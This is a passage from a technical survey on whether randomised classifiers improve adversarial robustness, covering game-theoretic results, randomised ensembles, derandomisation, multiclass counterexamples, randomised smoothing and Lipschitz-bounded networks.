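Classifiers with parallel boundaries are the other extreme. They can be built by taking any region that a classifier labels 1 and enlarging it equally on all sides, by a different margin for each further classifier. Pushing a 0 into one region also pushes it into every larger one, and pushing a 1 out of one region also pushes it out of every smaller one. A single perturbation therefore fools every member that the attacker could fool separately, so the gap is 0 everywhere and no mixture beats the best member.

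Filters A and B are of this kind, as are any two filters that compare the same score with different thresholds. Against a white-box attacker who gets a single attempt, drawing the threshold at random cannot reduce the adversarial risk below that of the best fixed threshold. Filter C is different because it has a second threshold on the other side of the email's score.

### An attacker who pays for each change

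In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) study a game in which the defender picks a two-label classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation for every input. The game has an equilibrium if there is a pair of strategies such that neither side can gain by changing only its own.

With the usual attacker, this game can have an equilibrium in deterministic strategies. In their example, the two classes form overlapping bell curves. The attacker moves every input as far as possible towards the boundary, and the defender's best boundary stays where it was. Pinot and colleagues find such an attacker unrealistic, because it alters even inputs that it cannot turn into errors and inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. They therefore charge the attacker a price λ, between 0 and 1, for each altered input. (In another version, the price is proportional to the distance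 moved.)

The attacker now alters only correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary, and pushes them across. The unaltered examples left in the strip along the boundary are ones the classifier already got wrong. The defender would therefore do better to reverse the classifier's labels in the strip, but the attacker would then do better with a different attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that, under either kind of penalty, no pair of deterministic strategies is an equilibrium. They conclude that no deterministic classifier can be robust to every attack. The theorem supports this in the sense that the defender can always find a better classifier once the attack is fixed. One deterministic classifier may still have the lowest worst-case risk of all deterministic classifiers.

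The other theorem shows how to improve on any deterministic classifier h₁ by randomising. Let h₂ be the best classifier against the best attack on h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and h₂ otherwise, gives the attacker a strictly lower score than h₁ alone, even when the attacker adapts to the mixture. The attacker's score is the expected loss minus the penalty for the attack.

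For example, suppose λ is 0.1, α is 0.95, and h₂ differs from h₁ only within ε of the boundary, where it gives the opposite label. If the attacker takes an input in this strip that h₁ classifies correctly and pushes it across the boundary, the attacker gains 0.9 against h₁ but only 0.85 against the mixture. For an input in the strip that h₁ already gets wrong, the defender's loss is 1 under h₁ and 0.95 under the mixture.

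Inputs between ε and 2ε from the boundary are safe under h₁ alone. Under the mixture, the attacker can move them into the strip, where h₂ misclassifies them. But this adds 0.05 to the expected loss, less than the 0.1 penalty for the move, so the attacker does not move them.

An attacker who faced no penalty for altering inputs would attack these inputs too, and they may well outnumber the ones that the mixture protects. Accordingly, the theorem requires α to be closer to 1 the smaller λ is, and no value of α satisfies its condition at λ = 0. The result may apply when every altered input costs the attacker money or risks detection. It does not apply to the attacker in the standard definition of adversarial risk. With two labels, for any given mixture, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well against that attacker.

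### When both sides randomise

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, return to the standard attacker, who faces no penalty, but let both sides randomise. The attacker may choose at random where to move each input. They prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, the order of play no longer matters. The lowest risk that the defender can guarantee against an attacker who knows the mixture equals the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee with a plan made before seeing the classifier. The game therefore always has approximate equilibria, as close to exact as desired. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture attains the lowest risk, which is always the case for a finite set of classifiers.

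In their example, half of the inputs lie at 0 on a line and have the label −1. The other half have the label +1, with equal numbers at the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move each input by at most 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of ½. Each has an adversarial risk of 1. An even mixture reduces this to ¾, because the attacker has to move each input at 0 either left or right, and either move fools only one classifier. If the attacker always moved these inputs to the right, the defender could switch to the left-hand classifier and reduce the risk to ½. So the attacker also has to choose between left and right with equal probability, and then neither side can improve its result.

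This is an equilibrium only if the defender has no other classifiers. A deterministic classifier that always answers +1 has a risk of ½, which is lower than the mixture's.

The general theorem shows that allowing the defender to randomise is enough to reach an equilibrium, but not that randomising is necessary. The best deterministic classifier may match the risk of the best mixture, though it can never have a lower one. Meunier and colleagues show that an optimal deterministic classifier always exists when the classes are far enough apart, and they leave open the exact conditions under which the defender needs randomness. They also prove that if the attacker has to commit first, a deterministic reply is as good as a randomised one, which agrees with Aaronson's point about fixed sources of data. Randomness can help only when the attacker responds to the classifier and the defender's class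 contains no deterministic classifier as good as the best mixture.

Such a shortage is easy to create with a small set of classifiers. Meunier and colleagues generated ten random linear classifiers for a task with one class centred on (0, 0) and the other split between clusters around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The best mixture had a lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier when the attacker's budget exceeded 2. A budget that large lets the attacker move a typical input more than halfway to the other class.

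### Similar risks and different weaknesses

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give a simple test for mixtures of two classifiers. Let r₁ and r₂ be their adversarial risks. Let m be the share of inputs at which the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same perturbation. An even mixture then has a risk of

(r₁ + r₂ − m) / 2.

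This is lower than both r₁ and r₂ if and only if m is greater than the difference between them. In that case, the even mixture is better than any other. Otherwise, no mixture beats the more robust classifier alone. Vorobeychik and Li earlier found a similar all-or-nothing rule for defenders who want to confuse a query attacker.

The rule follows from the formula for the gap. If the defender uses one classifier with probability p, the average gap is m times the smaller of p and 1 − p. The risk is therefore linear in p from 0 to ½ and from ½ to 1, so its lowest value lies at 0, ½ or 1. The result holds for any two classifiers, including neural networks, and for any bounded set of perturbations. With more than two classifiers, the risk is still piecewise linear and every local minimum is a global minimum, so a standard optimisation method can find the best probabilities.

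The test also limits how much mixing can reduce risk. An input counts towards m only if both classifiers are vulnerable there, so m cannot exceed the smaller of their two risks. The mixture's risk is therefore at least half the larger risk. Mixing two equally robust classifiers can at best halve their risk, and mixing a classifier with one that has twice its risk never helps.

The gain is usually far smaller than that, because perturbations tend to transfer, meaning that one made to fool a particular network often fools others too. Suppose two networks each have a risk of 50%. On 45% of inputs, one perturbation fools both networks, and on another 5%, each network can be fooled but only by a different perturbation. A mixture that uses each network half the time has a risk of 47.5%. If the second network's risk were 56% and nothing else changed, the mixture's risk would be 50.5%, and the defender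 should use the first network alone. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that transfer makes it very difficult in practice to make the share of inputs that require different perturbations large compared with the two risks.

The simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found makes this worse, because it gave networks of different designs nearly the same weakness. A defender who selects several short models from the same data is likely to have the same problem. To avoid it, the models would have to rely on different features, or at least place their boundaries on different sides of the inputs, as filters A and C do.

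Training the members to differ can make one of them too weak. Pinot and colleagues built a mixture for CIFAR-10 from an adversarially trained network and a second network trained normally on inputs altered to fool the first. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, this method gives the second network an adversarial risk of 100%. By their bound, the mixture's risk then cannot be below 50%. Pinot and colleagues had reported a risk of 45%, so their attack must have missed perturbations that would have worked. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* used a stronger attack and found that randomised ensembles of neural networks were more vulnerable than single adversarially trained networks.

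Other methods train the members to work together. Meunier and colleagues trained up to four networks against attacks on the current mixture, and reported accuracy under attack more than 1% better than with ordinary adversarial training. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Dbouk and Shanbhag add networks one after another, and their main claim is that the resulting mixture takes little computation to run. For each input, it runs only the member it draws, while a voting ensemble runs every member. They report robustness on a par with a voting ensemble for a fraction of the computation.

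Gnecco Heredia (2024) wrote in *Adversarial Robustness Through Randomization* that how to train a mixture's classifiers so that different perturbations fool them was still an open problem, and that the limits of the approach were unknown.

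## Can a deterministic classifier always match a randomised one?

So far, this report has compared mixtures only with their own members or with other classifiers of the same kind. Choosing between filters A and C by coin toss halves the risk of using either one alone, but Filter B is deterministic and has a risk of 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for every randomised classifier with two labels, some deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk at least as low. This deterministic classifier is derived directly from the randomised one.

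### Cutting the probabilities at a threshold

Call the labels 0 and 1, and let p(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier h answers 1 at the input x. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, and let hₜ be the deterministic classifier that answers 1 wherever p(x) is greater than t, and 0 everywhere else. The adversarial risk of h is then exactly the average risk of these classifiers over all thresholds:

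Rε(h) = ∫₀¹ Rε(hₜ) dt.

To see why, take an input whose correct label is 1, and let a be the lowest value of p within the attacker's reach. The attacker's best move against h gives an expected loss of 1 − a. Against hₜ, the attacker succeeds if p is at or below t somewhere within reach, which is the case for all thresholds from a to 1. These make up a share 1 − a of all thresholds, so the average loss is also 1 − a. For an input with the label 0, let b be the highest value of p within reach. The expected loss against h is b, and the attacker can fool hₜ for every t below b, which is a share b of the thresholds. The two sides agree at every input, so they also agree on average. (If p approaches its lowest value without reaching it, this affects only a single threshold and leaves the average unchanged.)

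An average cannot be lower than every number that goes into it, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier whose risk is no higher than h's.

For the even mixture of filters A and C, the probability of answering "spam" is 0 below 3.5, ½ between 3.5 and 4.5, 1 between 4.5 and 5.5, and ½ above 5.5. With a threshold below ½, the new filter labels everything above 3.5 as spam, so it is the same as Filter B and has a risk of 0. With a higher threshold, it labels only the range between 4.5 and 5.5 as spam, and its risk is ½. The average of the two risks is ¼, the same as the mixture's risk.

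The four-point example works out the same way. The even mixture of the lines f₁ and f₂ had a risk of ¼, lower than any single line could reach. A high threshold gives the rule "output +1 only where both lines output +1", which has a risk of 0. The point (0, 1) is safe because it lies more than 1 unit inside both lines. The points (−2.7, 1.1) and (2.7, 1.1) are safe because, for each, one line outputs −1 throughout the attacker's reach. The point (0, −2) is safe because the attacker would have to move it 1.25 units to reach the region where both lines output +1, and can move it only 1 unit. The rule "output +1 where either line does" has a risk of ½.

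The regions where the classifiers hₜ output 1 are nested, so the matching penny gap between them, introduced in the previous section, is 0 and mixing them gives no advantage.

### Votes in place of coin tosses

For a randomised ensemble, p(x) is the total weight of the members that output 1, so hₜ is a weighted vote. It does not have to be a majority vote, which can be a bad choice. Suppose an ensemble has three equally weighted members, half of all inputs are spam, and at every input the attacker can fool any two members at once but never all three. The mixture's risk is ⅔. The attacker can always fool a majority vote, so its risk is 1. The rule "spam if any member outputs spam" still classifies every spam input correctly, but the attacker can make it misclassify every legitimate one, so its risk is ½. Requiring all three members to output "spam" also gives a risk of ½. The average risk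 over the three rules is ⅔, as the theorem requires.

Averaging the members' outputs in the usual way does not give this guarantee. Dbouk and Shanbhag construct two linear classifiers whose average has a higher adversarial risk than either of them, whereas a randomised ensemble is never worse than its worst member. A defender who wants to replace random selection with a deterministic vote therefore has to find the right threshold. An ensemble of M equally weighted members has only M different votes to compare, but for neural networks it is difficult to measure the adversarial risk of even one.

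For input noise, p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier labels 1. With t = ½, hₜ is the smoothed classifier from randomised smoothing, and other thresholds generalise it slightly. Some deterministic hₜ is therefore at least as robust as a classifier that adds noise once and labels the result. Running hₜ takes more computation because it needs many noisy copies of each input.

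Describing the vote takes only slightly more bits than describing the mixture. Both descriptions include every member and its weight, and the vote's also includes its threshold. With 16 equally weighted members, the threshold takes 4 bits.

The theorem also shows when a class of classifiers already contains one as good as any mixture of its members. A vote returns 1 on a region built from unions and intersections of the regions where the members return 1. For three members with regions P, Q and R, a majority vote returns 1 on (P ∩ Q) ∪ (P ∩ R) ∪ (Q ∩ R). If a class contains every union and intersection of its regions, it contains all these votes, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that randomised ensembles of its members have no advantage. Filters that compare the same score with a single threshold form such a class, but classifiers with straight-line boundaries do not, because the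 intersection of two of their regions can be a wedge.

A limit on description length also breaks this condition. If two filters take 20 bits each to describe, the rule "spam if either filter answers spam" takes a little over 40, so a class of 20-bit filters may not contain it. A mixture of the two can therefore beat every 20-bit filter. But the mixture also takes a little over 40 bits, and its advantage usually disappears when deterministic classifiers are allowed the same length.

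### Why two labels leave no room for randomness

Other research reaches the same conclusion without starting from a mixture. Two inputs conflict if they have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other, so that the attacker can move both to the same point. At that point, the probabilities that any classifier, deterministic or randomised, gives the two labels add up to at most 1, so its losses on the two inputs add up to at least 1.

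Suppose there are n equally likely inputs with two labels, and at most m pairs of conflicting inputs can be formed without using any input twice. Then no classifier, deterministic or randomised, has an adversarial risk below m/n. Kőnig's theorem, from graph theory, implies that some set of m inputs includes at least one member of every conflict. A deterministic classifier can leave those m inputs unprotected and protect all the others, which no longer conflict, so its risk is exactly m/n.

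For continuous data, optimal transport replaces the pairs. It finds the most efficient way to rearrange one probability distribution into another, which here means matching as much of one class as possible with parts of the other class within 2ε. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, Pydi and Jog used this connection to prove that with two labels, deterministic classifiers can get as close as desired to the lowest possible adversarial risk. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, some deterministic classifier attains that minimum.

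These results are compatible with the finding of Meunier and colleagues that mixtures can beat every available deterministic classifier, because the two assume different sets of available classifiers. Pydi and Jog allow essentially any function from inputs to labels, including ones that nobody could write down or train. A defender limited to straight lines, or to one size of neural network, may not have the function proved to exist by the theorem. A mixture can then help, as it did when the defender had only filters A and C.

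Pinot and colleagues' theorem that some mixture improves on any deterministic classifier depends on a different attacker, one who incurs a penalty for every altered input. The threshold argument fails for this attacker. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 0.1, the attacker left an input alone if altering it would only lower the probability of the correct label from 1 to 0.95. Against the threshold classifiers, the same alteration causes a certain error for 5% of the thresholds and changes nothing for the rest. The attacker can therefore alter the input only when this causes an error, gaining 0.9 after the penalty each time, or 0.045 on average over all thresholds. The average risk of the threshold classifiers, which equals the mixture's risk when there is no penalty, is now higher, so the argument no longer guarantees a threshold classifier that matches the mixture.

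### Three labels and a triangle

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *The multimarginal optimal transport formulation of adversarial multiclass classification*, extend the transport approach to any number of classes, but the conclusion that randomness is unnecessary does not carry over. Their paper discusses a three-class example in which a randomised classifier beats every deterministic one, even when the defender can use any function. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, generalise the example and explain when such cases arise.

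The three inputs are the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with the labels 1, 2 and 3. They are equally likely and form a triangle with sides of about 1.41. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.78. The midpoint of each side is 0.71 from its two ends, so the attacker can move any two of the inputs to the same point. The centre of the triangle is 0.82 from each corner, so the attacker can't move all three to the same point.

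A deterministic classifier must return one label at each midpoint, so the attacker can fool it on at least one of that side's two endpoints. The classifier can therefore protect at most one of the three points. Always answering 1 protects one point, so the lowest deterministic risk is ⅔.

A randomised classifier can toss a fair coin between the two labels wherever two points are within reach, and return the obvious label where only one is. The correct label then has a probability of at least ½ everywhere the attacker can go, so the risk is ½. No classifier does better. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the lowest probabilities of the correct label that the attacker can force at the three points. Looking at the midpoints gives

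q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1.

Adding these gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so the average probability of a correct answer is at most ½.

The same randomised classifier is an even mixture of two deterministic ones. One always gives a contested place the label of the corner before it, going round the triangle, and the other gives it the label of the corner after it. The attacker can fool each of them at every point, so both have a risk of 1. But the attacker has to move each point in opposite directions to fool the two classifiers, so it can fool only one of them, and the mixture's risk is ½. With a budget above 0.82, the attacker could bring all three points to the centre. The three probabilities would then add up to at most 1, the lowest possible risk would be ⅔, and randomness would make no difference.

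Rings of conflicts have a similar effect. Suppose five equally likely points form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, since any three would include neighbours, so its risk is at least ⅗. A randomised classifier that tosses a coin between neighbours has a risk of ½. The gap arises because the number of points is odd. In a ring of six, a deterministic classifier can protect every other point and also reach ½.

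An odd ring cannot occur with two labels. Conflicting points have different labels, so the labels must alternate around the ring, which is possible only if the number of points is even. With a third label, an odd ring is possible, because the five points can have the labels 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues build on a method from Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*. For a finite set of points, the best deterministic classifier corresponds to the most probable set of points that contains at most one from each group the attacker can bring together. The best randomised classifier may instead protect each point to some degree between 0 and 1, as long as the degrees in each such group add up to no more than 1. For a given set of labelled points, the two can differ for some choice of the points' probabilities if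 and only if at least one of these patterns occurs:

- Every pair in some group of points conflicts, but the attacker cannot bring the whole group to one place, as in the triangle.
- An odd ring of five or more points has no conflicts except those between neighbours, or the reverse holds, so that the pairs that do *not* conflict form such a ring.

The distance measure also affects which of these cases can occur. If the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel, the points an attacker can reach from an image form a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point, so the triangle cannot occur, but the odd rings can.

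The advantage of randomising can be large. If K classes have one point each, arranged in K dimensions like the corners of the triangle, the best deterministic risk is 1 − 1/K, while the best randomised risk is still ½. With ten classes, these risks are 90% and 50%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct cases where many points share a label and the advantage is close to ½, including under the largest-change measure.

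It can be hard to tell whether a given dataset has such an advantage. Linear programming finds the best randomised risk efficiently, but a fast general method for deciding whether the advantage exceeds a given size would imply that P = NP. Checking whether one of the two patterns occurs is feasible, but finding one does not guarantee an advantage for the given probabilities.

These examples are all artificial, and a classifier that is wrong half the time is not very robust. With several labels, a randomised classifier can outperform every deterministic one, but only if the attacker is strong enough to make inputs from different classes coincide.

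### Storing the coin tosses

Derandomisation means replacing a randomised classifier with a deterministic one that performs about as well. A simple method works for ordinary error, where there is no attacker. In an appendix, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) divides the inputs into many regions, each with a small probability, then randomly chooses one classifier for each region and always uses it there. With about 1,000 regions, lucky and unlucky choices nearly cancel out, so the overall error is close to the randomised classifier's expected error.

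An attacker who knows the choices can undo this. If an input lies in a region with a good choice, the attacker may be able to push it into a neighbouring region with a bad one. So the stored choices have to work for every altered version of an input, not just on average.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a method that meets this requirement. The defender draws random seeds once and stores them. For each input, the defender runs the classifier with every stored seed and returns the majority answer. The number of seeds needed is on the order of log |A|, where |A| is the number of altered versions of an input that the attacker may submit.

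A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the randomised classifier gives the correct label with a probability of at least ⅔ on every altered version of x. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), a majority vote over t seeds is wrong on any one version with a probability of at most e^(−t/18). The chance that it is wrong on at least one version is at most |A| times as large. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

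t = 18 · ln(|A| / δ).

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If the attacker can change each number by up to 8 steps in either direction, |A| is 17³⁰⁷², and with δ = 1% the formula gives about 157,000 seeds as sufficient. If the defender first rounds the image so coarsely that only a million distinct versions remain, 332 seeds are enough. Fewer may do in practice, but each seed adds another run of the classifier to every prediction.

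The resulting classifier may be much better than the original. If the correct label has a probability of ⅔ under the strongest attack, the randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of ⅓, while the vote's risk is close to 0, even though the attacker knows all the seeds. Ahmadi and colleagues applied their method to Random Projection Filters, a defence in which some of a neural network's filters are random, and found that the deterministic version withstood various attacks better.

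The method needs a clear majority for the correct label. Where an attack can push the probability of the correct label below ½, voting lowers it further. In the triangle, the best randomised classifier gives the correct label a probability of exactly ½ at the contested places, so no number of stored seeds can produce a reliable majority.

### How long is the deterministic substitute?

Epstein (2023), in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited*, measures the price of derandomisation in description length. Let K(F) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the probabilities of a random function F, and let S be a finite list of inputs with the answers they should get. Some deterministic function G then gives all the right answers and has a length of at most

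K(G) ≤ K(F) + log₂(1 / P[F gets all of S right]) + I(S; H),

apart from smaller terms. H is the halting sequence, which records for every program whether it ever stops. No algorithm can compute it. I(S; H) is the number of bits by which access to H would shorten the description of S. For data from a simple random source, the chance that this number exceeds n shrinks roughly like 2⁻ⁿ, so it is normally negligible.

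The other two terms correspond to the two parts of the MDL sum. For example, if F gets each of 1,000 labels right independently with probability 0.9, the middle term is about 152 bits. A deterministic program can therefore get all 1,000 right while being only about 152 bits longer than F, plus the smaller terms, and it does not have to list the inputs.

Epstein applies the same idea to agents that play against an environment. If a random agent wins with probability at least p, some deterministic agent also wins and is longer by only about log₂(1/p) bits, again with a term for information about H. A winning series of coin tosses might be very long, but the proof shows that a short program can generate a list of roughly 1/p series that will normally include a winner, and log₂(1/p) bits are enough to identify it. In one of Epstein's examples, an agent follows connections in a network at random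 and finds a goal with probability of about 1/n, where n is the number of connections. With a million connections, about 20 bits are enough for a deterministic agent to find the goal.

*22 Examples of Solution Compression via Derandomization* (Epstein, 2023) describes a game similar to matching pennies. In each of N rounds, the player and the environment both choose 0 or 1. The player wins a point if the choices differ and loses one if they match. The environment can react to the player's earlier choices, but the player sees nothing. For every environment and large enough N, some deterministic player scores √N, or 100 points in 10,000 rounds, and this player has a short description unless the environment contains a lot of information about the halting sequence. The description can be short because a player who tosses coins reaches that score about 16% of the time, so specifying a successful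 sequence of choices takes only about 3 bits.

This is consistent with the earlier result that an opponent can make any deterministic learner err in every round. Epstein's environment is fixed first, and the deterministic player can then be chosen to suit it, whereas the opponent in the earlier game knows the learner's program and can adapt to it. Each environment has a short deterministic player that beats it, but no single deterministic player beats every environment. The coin tosser needs no knowledge of the environment, while Epstein offers no practical way to find the right deterministic player.

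In another kind of game, the environment gives the agent penalties. Epstein proves that if a random agent's expected total penalty is below n, some deterministic agent has a total penalty below 2n and is no longer than the random one, apart from the usual small terms and the information about H. At least half of the random agent's possible runs must have totals below 2n, or the expected total would exceed n, so picking out a good run takes about one bit.

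The information about H can be decisive, though. In Epstein's example, the agent names an i-bit number in round i, and the penalty is 2ⁿ if that number can be compressed by n bits. A 100-bit number with a 60-bit description costs 2⁴⁰, about a trillion. A random agent can toss a coin for each bit. Few numbers are very compressible, so its expected penalty is below 1 per round, and its program is a few lines long. To keep its total penalty below 2,000 over 1,000 rounds, a deterministic agent must name a number in the last round with no description shorter than 990 bits. A short program alone cannot produce such a number, because the program would itself be a shorter description. Epstein concludes that any deterministic agent that keeps its penalty below twice the number of rounds must be very complex.

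For MDL, this means that a short randomised program may have no equally short deterministic substitute. A learner that compares only deterministic models would then find no short model that works, even though a short randomised one exists. But the example needs an environment that can measure how compressible any number is, which no algorithm can do. Against an opponent with limited computing power, a short program with a secret 128-bit key should do almost as well as one with real coin flips, if pseudorandom functions are as secure as cryptographers believe.

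## What can be guaranteed by adding random noise to the input?

A vote over many noisy copies of an input matches a classifier that adds noise once, and it also lets software prove how far an attacker would have to move a particular input to change its label. This distance is called the certified radius. The method, randomised smoothing, is the main defence in which randomness leads to a proof rather than only to success against the attacks people have tried.

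Smoothing works because large random changes make small flaws matter less. Suppose Filter B, which labels everything at 3.5 or above as spam, has a flaw that lets through emails between 4.30 and 4.35. A spammer who can move an email from 5 by up to 1 will move it into the gap. Now suppose the filter is smoothed with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5. Wherever the spammer puts the email, Filter B still labels at least 80% of the noisy copies as spam, because few of them land in so narrow a gap.

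### The procedure

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They first train the base classifier on noisy images, because a network that has only seen clean ones may not recognise them under noise. To certify an image, the software then does the following:

1. It makes 100 noisy copies, runs the base classifier on each and notes the most frequent label.
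2. It makes 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many get that label.
3. From the count, it works out a lower confidence bound on p, the share of all possible noisy copies that get the label. The bound is too high with a probability of at most 0.1%.
4. If the bound is above ½, it returns the label and a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The second batch of copies has to be fresh because the most common label in the first batch may have been the most common partly by chance.

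The software needs far fewer noisy copies of an image to label it than to certify it. It abstains from labelling only if the winning label's lead could easily be due to chance. In Cohen and colleagues' tests of labelling alone on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the software abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

### Where the radius comes from

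Suppose there are two classes, and the base classifier f gives label A to a share p > ½ of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x by δ, the noisy copies are centred on x + δ instead, and the smoothed label stays A if f still gives label A to more than half of them.

The only thing known about f is p, so the proof looks for the f that would do worst after the move. This f must give label A to a share p of the old copies but to as few of the new ones as possible. It therefore answers A in places that are much more likely under the old cluster than under the new one. For two Gaussian clusters of the same width, those places lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. (The argument is the same as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test between two hypotheses.)

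Only the position along the direction of δ now matters. Measured from x in units of σ, the old copies have a standard Gaussian position, and the worst f answers A below Φ⁻¹(p). The move shifts all the copies by ‖δ‖/σ, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean (ℓ2) length of δ. The share that still gets label A is therefore

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which is above ½ exactly when

‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If the attacker moves the image by 0.5, at least 61% of the noisy copies still get the original label, so the majority vote doesn't change.

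With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share of the copies. The procedure above assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining copies, which reduces the formula to the two-class one.

p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the classifier could be the worst f, whose label changes just beyond this distance. The radius is exact for a classifier with a straight boundary. For example, the boundary of the unflawed Filter B is 1.5 away from an email at 5. With σ = 1, about 93% of the noisy copies count as spam, and the formula also gives 1.5. For other boundaries, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance. Filter C labels as spam only what lies between 3.5 and 5.5. With σ = 1, the formula gives a certified radius of about 0.32 for an email at 5, while the smoothed filter's boundary is about 0.43 away.

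### Why even unanimous votes have a limit

Suppose all 100,000 copies get the same label. The software still can't conclude that p is 1, because a p slightly below 1 would often give the same result. It can rule out only those values of p for which 100,000 agreements in a row would have had a probability below 0.001. The lower bound is therefore

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993,

and Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.81. So 100,000 unanimous copies certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that always returns the same label and can't be fooled at any distance. With 1,000 copies the limit is about 2.5σ, and with a million it is about 4.3σ. More sampling is a slow way to reach larger radii.

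### What the randomness contributes

The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which is deterministic. The random samples only estimate its answer, and the 0.1% is the chance that the estimate is wrong. The proof doesn't require the defender to hide anything about the network or the noise level.

The sampled vote gives a slightly weaker guarantee than the ideal one, because an attacker can move an image almost to the certified radius, where the vote may be nearly tied, and make the software abstain. The attacker must also be unable to predict the noise patterns.

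Pinot, Meunier and colleagues take a different approach in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. They add noise once, return whatever label comes out, and bound how much an attacker can shift the probabilities of the labels. Their measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The answer is wrong" is such an event. If no move within the budget shifts the distribution of labels by more than s in total variation, then

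adversarial risk ≤ ordinary risk + s.

For Gaussian noise, s is easy to calculate, because two clusters of noisy copies whose centres are a distance r apart differ by 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 in total variation. Processing by the network cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the label distributions differ by at most this amount. A 2019 paper by the same group covers a wider family of noise distributions.

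On CIFAR-10, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues report an accuracy of over 0.82 without attacks and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the formula limits the loss at this distance to 38 percentage points, about the difference between the two figures. Pinot and colleagues describe images with pixel values from −1 to 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues use 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.5 in the first paper may correspond to only 0.25 in the second.

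This guarantee takes little computation because it needs only the average accuracy under noise and no sampling for each image, but the output is still random. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the total variation bound guarantees that a single noisy answer is right at least 52% of the time after a move of 0.5. The sharper Gaussian calculation raises this to 61%, and the majority vote is always right. The total variation bound can also certify the vote, but only up to a radius of about 0.52, while the Gaussian calculation certifies it up to 0.64. The vote can be certified because noise makes the probabilities change slowly as the input moves, so the most likely label stays the same within the certified radius.

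### Guarantees without random noise

A network can also be built so that its scores change slowly in the first place. A function has the Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certificate. Suppose a network gives each class a score and returns the class with the highest one. If the winner leads the runner-up by m, the cheapest way to close the gap is to lower one score by m/2 and raise the other by m/2, a Euclidean change of m/√2. The label is therefore safe within

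m / (L√2)

of the input. With a lead of 1 and L = 1, that is about 0.71. The network calculates its scores anyway, so the certificate takes a single run (a forward pass).

Smoothing has a similar effect without constraining the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier, and that their theorem follows from this.

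Nobody knows a useful value of the Lipschitz constant L for an ordinary network. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, and the certified radius shrinks as the bound grows. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by keeping every layer's constant at 1. Many of them use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Training also has to widen the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, or the certified radii will be correct but close to zero.

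The restriction limits what such networks can learn. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, shows that a small Lipschitz constant caps a standard measure of a network's capacity to fit data. Attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant in their usual form. Transformers are built from these layers, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

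Larger networks nevertheless do better. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion weights. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, making the layers four times as wide raised the share of images certified at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. This agrees with earlier evidence that robust networks need capacity.

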